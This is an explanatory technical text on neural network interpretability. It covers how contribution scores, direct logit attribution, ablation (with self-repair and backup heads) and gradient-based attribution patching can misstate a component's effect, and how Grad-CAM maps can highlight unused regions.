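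### Effects that cancel

Contributions can also cancel at a single neuron, because its activation reaches the output along many paths. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the function d = a + b − ab, which the previous section used with both activations at 1. Their network computes it as d = a + b − c, where c = ab is a third neuron, so a raises the output directly and lowers it through c.

Let a = 1 and b = 2, with a baseline of zero. The output is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The slope of d with respect to a is 1 − b, which falls from 1 to −1 as b rises from 0 to 2. Its average is 0, so the integrated gradients contribution of a is 0. The separate paths show why:

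| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| a directly to d | +1 |
| a through c to d | −1 |
| b directly to d | +2 |
| b through c to d | −1 |

The contributions of a and b are 0 and 1, which correctly sum to the output. Yet removing a raises the output from 1 to 2, and removing b leaves it at 1. Anyone who used these contributions to predict which ablation would change the output would choose the wrong neuron. This happens because c lowers the output by 2, and integrated gradients assigns half of that reduction to each of a and b, but ablating either one removes the whole reduction by making the product zero.

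Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a trained network, a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They chose a neuron in the first hidden layer that was often active and generally important, but whose activation poorly predicted its contribution. On images of a 3, it was highly active but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. On images of other digits, it consistently lowered that score.

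The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to each digit's score. On images of a 3, its positive and negative paths to the score for 3 were both strong but nearly cancelled, so its net effect was small. The positive and negative totals were about as large as those for the scores for 8 and 9, on which the neuron had large net effects. Some neurons in the next layer also had a small net effect because their paths cancelled, while others had only weak paths.

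This result doesn't depend much on the method. Liu and colleagues used black, gray, white and average images as baselines, and the positive and negative totals changed little. They also set all the positive paths to their baseline values at once, then all the negative ones, and the output changed by about the sum of the contributions.

To see how common cancellation is, they compared the total size of each neuron's positive and negative effects, ignoring signs, with the size of its net effect. They did this for every first-layer neuron and every combination of digit shown and digit scored. The ratio of total to net effect was about three times larger for full paths than for connections to the next layer, and nearly the same in three networks trained from different starting points. Some increase was inevitable, because splitting a connection into paths can reveal cancellation but never remove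 it. For example, a connection with a net effect of +1 may contain paths with effects of +5 and −4. Only the size of the increase is informative, and it was measured in small networks on an easy task.

In language models, cancellation between neurons also affects how many of them seem to matter. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the contributions opposing a prediction were typically about 20 times the net total in one model, and 7 times across eighteen models. It also found that the number of components accounting for 90% of a prediction in the first model depended on which total the 90% was measured against.

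| 90% of what? | Components needed |
|---|---|
| The net total, with signs | 53 |
| The positive contributions | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring signs | 23,971 |

Suppose two neurons contribute 2 and 1, two hundred contribute 0.1 each, and another two hundred contribute −0.1 each. The net total is 3, which equals the sum of the top two contributions. The positive contributions sum to 23, and reaching 90% of that takes 179 neurons. The absolute values sum to 43, and reaching 90% of that takes 359 neurons. It would be correct to say that either two neurons or 359 neurons explain the prediction, but the two-neuron claim depends on hundreds of small contributions continuing to cancel.

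Grouping neurons hides cancellation for the same reason. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) first treated the last MLP layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B as a single pathway, then separated out the one-eighth of its neurons that contributed most to the relevant computation. The measured cancellation more than tripled, although the inputs and the changes made to the network were the same.

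Some scores build the cancellation into their definition. *RACE* (2026) measures how far a neuron's output extends in the direction of its MLP block's combined output. If two neurons add (1, 5) and (1, −5), the block adds (2, 0), and each neuron gets a score of 1 although it moved the residual stream by about 5.1. These scores describe the neurons' combined effect, but they would badly underestimate the effect of removing one neuron, because nothing would then cancel the other's 5 or −5.

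### Direct logit attribution

One popular score counts only a single path. Direct logit attribution measures how much a component, such as a neuron or an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block), directly pushes the score of a word. (Logit is the technical name for that score.) For a neuron it is:

direct effect = activation × (output vector · word's vector) / S

S is the number by which the model rescales the residual stream just before making its prediction. Apart from S, the direct effect is the neuron's activation times its static score from the first section. Computing it requires no gradients or extra forward passes. The direct effects of all the components add up to the word's score, apart from any constant the model adds.

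The method assumes that whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there until the end. If a neuron raises the score of "bottom" by 2, and a later attention head reads the neuron's output and adds −0.9 times that output to the stream, the direct effects are +2 for the neuron and −1.8 for the head. Their sum is correct, but the neuron's +2 greatly overstates its importance. Removing the neuron would also remove the head's −1.8, so the score would fall by only 0.2.

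Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. They measured how much of one attention head's output was still in the residual stream at each stage:

share remaining = (residual stream · head's output) / (length of head's output)²

The head is in the first layer, and its share stayed near 1 through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90% of it. To check that these six were responding to the first-layer head, Janiak and colleagues hid its output from them. The share remaining after the third layer's attention block was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally.

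Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first-layer head seems to favour "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its measured effect in favour of "bottom" stayed about the same, so the head can't have been using the prompt to choose the word. The same replacement strongly changed the direct effects of four other heads.

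This is one unusual head in a small model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the prompts to fool the method. They recommend trying prompts with different correct answers and checking direct effects against interventions. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) supports checking against interventions. In a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, direct logit attribution selected larger circuits than interventions did, with substantially more components than necessary. However, the size of those circuits depends on an arbitrary cut-off.

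### Work that other parts would take over

In the remaining case, the neuron affects the output, but removing it would make little difference. For example, if two neurons have activations a and b, both equal to 1, and the output is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), then y is 1. As a and b rise together from 0, y rises until both reach 1/2 and then stays level, so integrated gradients gives each neuron 1/2. Removing either one leaves y at 1 because the other is enough, while removing both lowers y to 0.

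All three functions in this section output 1 with both neurons present and 0 with both removed. They differ in their output when only one neuron is removed.

| Function | a, b | Contribution of a (integrated gradients) | Output without a | Output without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b + ReLU(a − 10) | 8, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b − ab | 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

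Integrated gradients gives 0 in the first two rows, and removing *a* has no effect in the first and third, so neither measurement alone is enough to identify the cause.

Some parts of language models behave like a and b in the third row. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on about 1,200 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the most likely word's score, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that score fell.

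They expected the replacement to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggested, since it removes that effect and might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the same word's score by more than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the most likely word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

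McGrath and colleagues use two toy cases to distinguish these responses. In both, y = x + f, and x normally equals the input u. With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. With self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and becomes u when x is set to zero, so y is u either way. Setting x to zero therefore leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though x normally supplies the whole output with self-repair and never affects it with erasure.

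The Chinchilla model also does this, although it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This rules out an earlier guess that learning from dropout is the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect also appears in ordinary text and when only one attention head is missing. They define it as:

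self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many later heads across several families of models, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, it was almost absent on some tokens and larger than the direct effect on others, where removing the head improved the prediction.

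Some of it needs no backup at all. Before making a prediction, the model divides the residual stream by S, which grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything else counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the word's original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets, on average, around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they call the figure a rough guide.

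Another part comes from individual neurons in later layers that partly erase what the head wrote, so removing the head also removes the erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In a smaller model, the neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still useful despite self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when self-repair hides part of their effect. The risk of underestimating a component is greater for borderline components and on narrow tasks where self-repair can be complete.

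### Redundancy among neurons

Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and whole layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of redundancy among MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons, each in a different layer, promote words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers, then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different.

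| Neurons removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron is the strongest of the six. On its own, it reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. An experimenter who ablated these neurons one at a time in this setting would conclude that none of them matters.

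Other groups are much less redundant. In one group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A small ablation effect is therefore ambiguous, but a large one is strong evidence that the network depends on the neuron in the state being tested.

### Dormant backups or counterweights?

Researchers disagree about what the compensating parts do before another part is removed. They may be dormant until something else fails, or they may have been counteracting the removed part all along.

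Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the first view in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying of that name. Removing all three lowers the 2.57 lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects.

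Gong and colleagues prove that activation, gradient and individual ablation effect together can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For example, let y = a + ReLU(b − 2a), with a and b both at 1, and add a neuron n, also at 1, whose output is not used. The ReLU gives 0, so y is 1. Both b and n have a gradient of 0, and removing either leaves y unchanged. If a is removed, however, b supplies the whole output, while n still has no effect.

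To find the backup heads, they measured each head's ablation effect twice, once in the normal model and once with the three main heads removed, and looked for heads whose effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94. The best method that used only the normal model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

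A backup may not always exist. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for the concept of animacy, then searched the rest of the network for a replacement. It found no strong compact backup in any of four models, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent repair is usually the release of a counterweight. In each of four language models judging statements as true or false, one or two neurons strongly influenced the verdict. Giving those neurons the activations they have on the opposite statement cut the total effect on the verdict by 53 to 57%.

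Instead of deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it in steps. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the activations for the true and false versions, and −1 is the full swap. At each dose, they measured how much a later component helped the correct verdict. A dormant backup should stay at its normal level until the signal gets weak enough, then rise. A component that was responding all along should follow a straight line:

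contribution = constant + slope × λ

For example, with a constant of 1 and a slope of −3, the component contributes −2 normally, +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 after the full swap. It responds to the signal at the same rate throughout, even though it seems to compensate for the swap.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a line, and all seven heads were counterweights.

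This is good evidence that many compensating parts are active in the normal model, but weaker evidence that all of them are. Ahmad and colleagues used a single true-or-false task for their main tests and chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small didn't fit the pattern. Gong and colleagues' proof shows only that dormant backups are possible.

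The two groups also removed different components in different ways, which can affect which mechanism seems to explain the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on a matched statement needn't reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas deleting a head often does.

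The disagreement matters in practice because counterweights and dormant backups require different tests. A counterweight already has an effect in the normal model, so a researcher can find it by measuring negative contributions there. The researcher can find a dormant backup only by removing the part it would replace and measuring again.

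## How far are gradient estimates from the effect of actually changing a neuron?

A language model has too many parts to change one at a time and measure each effect. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a matched input, requires a separate forward pass for each neuron at each token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion of these neuron-token pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, then patch only the components that look important.

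### The estimate and its error

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed an estimate that needs two forward passes, one for each input, and a single backward pass:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − current activation) × gradient

This is activation × gradient with the matched input as the baseline and the sign reversed, because a contribution measures what the current activation adds, while patching measures the effect of replacing it. For a component with many numbers, such as an attention head's output, we add up the products. In GPT-2 XL, patching every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda calculates that estimating all these effects takes about as much compute as four forward passes.

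A Taylor expansion shows what the estimate leaves out. Let a be the current activation, δ the change to it, and F the output as a function of this activation, with everything else about the input fixed. Then:

F(a + δ) − F(a) = F′(a)δ + ½F″(a)δ² + remainder

The left side is the true effect, and F′(a)δ is the estimate. The error is therefore ½F″(a)δ² plus a remainder, where F″ is the curvature, or the rate at which the slope changes. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L between a and a + δ, the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6 in absolute value.

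Suppose the output is a³ and we patch the activation from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 8, so the true effect is 7. The slope at 1 is 3, so the gradient estimate is 3. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the curvature term is ½ × 6 × 1² = 3, and the remainder is 1. If we patch from 1 to 1.5 instead, the estimate halves to 1.5, but the curvature term drops to a quarter of its previous value and the remainder to an eighth. The error falls from 57% of the true effect to 37%.

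The error also depends on the direction of the patch. From 2 to 1, the true effect is −7, but the slope at 2 is 12, so the estimate is −12. The gradient overestimates the size of the effect in this direction and underestimates it from 1 to 2.

### What early tests found

Nanda compared estimates with real patches on GPT-2 small's name-copying task. The two agreed well for the outputs of single attention heads and of most layers, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. The expansion predicts this, since replacing the whole residual stream is a large change.

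Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested the estimate on edges, the connections through which one component feeds another. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for little of the variation in true effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that the estimates were about twice too large. The slope is weak evidence for this because it equals the correlation (√0.27, or 0.52) times the ratio of the two spreads, so a slope of 0.531 shows only that the estimates and the true effects had nearly the same spread. They got better evidence by gradually changing a few outlying edges. For those edges, the output curved away from the straight line that the estimate assumes, and the estimate was too large.

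Despite this, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by their estimated effects recovered known circuits better than an automated search using real patches. Recovering a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the others, so the estimates can be useful even when their sizes are wrong. Human researchers identified the known circuits, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect.

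They also point out that the method fails completely when the output to explain is the KL divergence between the patched and the original predictions. This divergence is 0 before any patch and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum. Every gradient there is zero, and so is every estimate, whatever the components do. Estimates are also unreliable wherever the gradient is near zero, as with saturation, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes integrated gradients as a remedy.

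Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but receive small estimates. False alarms do little harm because actually patching the component reveals the error, but researchers don't patch components they have already ruled out based on the estimates. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these misleadingly small estimates in the Pythia family of language models.

One source of error is saturated attention. A head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on vectors called queries and keys. When only one key changes, its token's weight follows a sigmoid function of the score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score by 8, the weight drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88, but the gradient estimate is −0.02. An improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each replaced query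 or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. In an earlier example, a neuron added 2 to the score of "bottom" and a later head subtracted 1.8, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the head's part by 10%, the estimated total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer with the head leaves the neuron's +2. Of the three neurons whose estimates this improved most in one test, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

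### Does the error come from the neuron or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tried to find what causes the error. If most of it came from an MLP neuron's nonlinearity f, a researcher could correct the estimate with the curvature f″(z), which is easy to calculate from the neuron's input z.

Zhang and Wang compared the local curvature, f″(z), with the curvature of the whole network with respect to z in three model families. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Adding ½f″(z)δ² to the gradient estimates produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than those of the uncorrected estimates. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that earlier corrections failed because they used only local curvature.

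This is convincing for attention heads, since they patched a head's output after its nonlinear step. For neurons, the comparison is less decisive. If G is the output as a function of the activation, the chain rule gives:

network curvature = G′ × f″(z) + G″ × f′(z)²

If the later layers only multiply the activation by 50, G″ is 0 and all the curvature comes from the neuron, yet the network's curvature is 50 times f″(z). G′ also varies between neurons, which would weaken the correlation even if f caused all of the error. A local correction that includes G′ would be a fairer test.

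Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that the nonlinearity f strongly affects the accuracy of gradient estimates. Replacing a neuron's value before f is the same intervention as replacing it after f, but the estimates differ. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for values taken before f and 6.2% for values taken after it. The later layers are the same in both cases, so most of the larger error must come from f.

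We defined activations as values after the nonlinearity, so the smaller error applies to them. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen these values because they make the rest of the calculation more linear. Zhang and Wang's curvature correction does little for activations, typically reducing the error by 2% in Pythia-2.8B and 7% in Pythia-410M. Before the nonlinearity, the correction lowers Pythia-2.8B's error from 35.4% to 15.6%, which is still more than twice the uncorrected error for activations. For neurons, it is therefore better to use the value after the nonlinearity, which requires no extra computation.

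### Correcting for curvature

The correction adds the curvature term back to the estimate. For a component with many numbers, this term is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix of the rates at which the slope for each number changes with every other number.

The matrix can be very large, but the calculation needs only its product with δ. A backward pass gives the gradient g. Differentiating the dot product g · δ in another backward pass gives Hδ, and then:

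corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δ · (Hδ)

In the a³ example, this raises the estimate from 3 to 6, close to the true value of 7. The remainder accounts for the rest of the error.

The curvature term also serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate:

reliability score = |½δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. The example has a score of 3/3 = 1, so correcting for curvature could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

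The curvature correction can overshoot when the change is large. Suppose the output is 1 − e^(−a) and we patch the activation a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 0.95 and the gradient estimate is 3. The curvature term is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which is further from the true effect and has the wrong sign.

The multi-step version divides the change into equal steps and applies the correction at each step, using the slope and curvature at that point. Five steps of 0.6 give 0.88 in this example. With K steps, the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of K². In the a³ example, two steps give 6.75, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.25.

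Neither version would help with the saturated ReLU from an earlier section. Its slope is zero, and the curvature term is also zero because a ReLU has no curvature except at its corner. The method needs smooth functions such as SiLU.

Zhang and Wang tested it on three tasks, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were copying a name, completing a fact, and continuing a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

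| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% |
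| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.41% | 0.62% | Not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 rows, but the median reduction was only about 26%. In their text, Zhang and Wang report reductions of 72 to 90% for attention heads, which only one row reaches. Those figures match the typical reduction across all heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the median error over all heads fell from 5.4% to 0.5%. That is a real improvement, but a researcher looking for a circuit cares most about the few strongest heads, which are the ones the table covers.

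The exception is Pythia-410M on the name task, where the error more than doubled because the changes in activation were too large for a single step, as in the example with 1 − e^(−a). Five steps reduced the error to slightly below its original value.

Errors on facts stayed high even with five steps, and curvature may not be the only cause. Integrated gradients computed for one head at a time should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M's name task the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Some of the error in the table probably comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between what the estimates and the measurements calculate.

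### The head in 27th place

A poor estimate can leave an important attention head out of a circuit. One head in GPT-2 small helps the model detect that a name has occurred twice. Over 50 prompts, it had the 7th largest true effect of the model's 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by estimated effect would have missed it.

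The curvature correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, and moved the head up to 12th place. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use as a warning level. The correction raised the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 from 95% to 100%, but the rank correlation between the estimated and true order of all 144 heads barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567.

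The score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. Zhang and Wang applied it to 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to find estimates that were off by more than 50%. With the warning level at 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. Most of its mistakes involved components with very small changes or very small effects. When they excluded components in the bottom quarter on either measure, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly.

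The computation required is a more serious problem. Calculating the correction separately for one head takes at least two backward passes, while patching that head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. The correction therefore saves time only when one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe a way to do this, but multiplying H by the changes to all components at once also adds a term for every pair of components that interact, so the result is no longer the correction for changing one component alone.

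### Correcting with a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a few real patches to gauge roughly how far off the other gradient estimates are. This is possible because, on a given prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign.

Guided-AP makes 256 real patches per layer. It ranks the neurons by estimated effect, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight neurons from each. It then adds the median error of these 64 neurons to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't patch. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates.

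Using the median matters because a few errors are very large. If five neurons have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, the median is 0.2 but the mean is 1.16, and correcting by the mean would make most estimates worse. The sample also has to include ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

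The following results are for the name task in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error for a layer is the sum of its neurons' absolute errors divided by the sum of their absolute true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Real patches for the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Five-step curvature correction for 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
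| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Real patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons for curvature in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons. Guided-AP was much faster and more accurate. Across three tasks, its average error was 17 to 26% lower than the error from using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

The uncorrected estimates were already very good, with errors between 1.4% and 1.8% on all three tasks. Both Guided-AP and patching the largest estimates found the ten most important neurons almost every time, so a researcher who only wants to know which neurons matter would gain little from the correction. Syed and colleagues reported an R² of only 0.27, but they tested connections between whole components in a much smaller model, and changing a single neuron is usually a smaller intervention.

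Zhang and colleagues also used real patches to correct estimates of average effects over many prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, they patched some heads on 50 prompts, calculated the average error in each head's estimate, and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. On a fact-completion task, this cut the error in the averages by 75 to 79% without any patches on the new prompts. Using the average measured effects from the 50 prompts instead was much worse, so the errors carry over between prompts better than the effects do.

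On the name task, the same procedure increased the error by 52% in one of the two models. A correction reduces an average error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice as large as the error. If a head's estimates are too low by 0.3 on average, adding 0.5 leaves them too high by only 0.2, but adding 0.7 leaves them too high by 0.4. Zhang and colleagues had patched heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Even in the cases where the method helped, it became worthwhile only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

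### When an estimate is good enough

Gradient estimates work best for choosing what to patch. Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter, patching components in order of estimated effect until they have found the important ones. They judged methods by how quickly this finds the largest true effects, and attribution patching beat every alternative they tried. They did not test whether the estimates had the right size. Errors of 20% or even 50% are acceptable in a filter if the important components still rank above the cut-off.

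Kramár and colleagues also check for missed components by patching random subsets of the components below the cut-off. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. If the effects roughly add up, the difference approximates the component's own effect. From many subsets, they calculate an upper limit on the effect of any missed component, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. For neurons averaged over many prompts, they recommend attribution patching without the AtP* repairs, because the cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt.

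Gradients estimate the size of an effect more reliably when the change is small and the output responds to it almost linearly. Single neurons after their nonlinearity usually meet these conditions, as do the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the residual stream. For such features in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found a correlation of at least 0.9996 between estimates and true effects before any correction. Estimates are less reliable for whole layers and the residual stream, but there are few enough of these to patch directly unless the prompt is very long.

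The accuracy of gradient estimates also depends on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared estimates with real patches in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions and patched the output of whole attention layers. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. When they reversed directions such as "left" and "right" in the instructions, the estimates for several of π0.5's layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while the true effects were strongly negative. Real patches were needed to discover this failure, and the two models differ in too many ways to say why the estimate failed in only one of them.

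## How can a contribution map highlight something the network did not use?

A contribution map turns scores into a picture, often a photograph with bright patches over the parts that scored highest. Besides calculating the scores, the software may average gradients, stretch a small grid over a large image, change the rules of the backward pass, or replace part of the network with a simpler model. Any of these steps can brighten an area that contributed nothing to the output.

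### Averaging before multiplying

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods for image classifiers, works on the grids of activations from a convolutional layer, usually the last one. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid, multiplies the whole grid by that average, and adds up the channels:

Grad-CAM at a position = Σ over channels (channel's average gradient × activation there)

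It then sets negative values to zero, scales the rest to between 0 and 1, and stretches the result over the image. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging:

HiResCAM at a position = Σ over channels (gradient there × activation there)

This is activation × gradient from the earlier section, summed over channels.

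Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one channel with two positions, and the activation is 2 on the left and 4 on the right. The class score is a weighted sum of the two activations, so its gradients are the weights. The table compares three networks that differ only in those weights, and it shows each method's values before the method drops the negative ones.

| Weights (left, right) | Class score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
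|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 0 |
| 3, −1 | 2 | 2, 4 | 6, −4 |
| 1, 1 | 6 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |

The average weight is always 1, so Grad-CAM gives all three networks the same map, with the right side brightest. But the right side has no effect on the score in the first network and lowers it in the second.

HiResCAM's values add up to the class score in every row. Draelos and Carin proved that this holds whenever the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, which gives each activation at each position its own weight. The sum leaves out any constant that the fully connected layer adds. In such networks, HiResCAM highlights exactly the positions that raised the score. ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet average each channel's grid before the fully connected layer, so every position in a channel has the same weight, as in the third row. The two methods agree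 for these networks, so Grad-CAM has the same guarantee. Neither method has this guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, or for maps made at earlier layers, because the score is no longer a plain weighted sum of the activations. Problems such as saturation can then return.

People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a network for which HiResCAM is exact. For most of the 20 kinds of object, the workers rated the Grad-CAM map as bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (average IoU 0.32, compared with 0.29 for HiResCAM). Draelos and Carin argue that overlap is the wrong test, because if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks. In chest scans, Grad-CAM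 gave the impression that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a modified VGG16 whose last convolutional layer had 14 rows. They masked the lower 9 rows by permanently setting the weights leading out of them to zero, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still classified well. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% without the mask.

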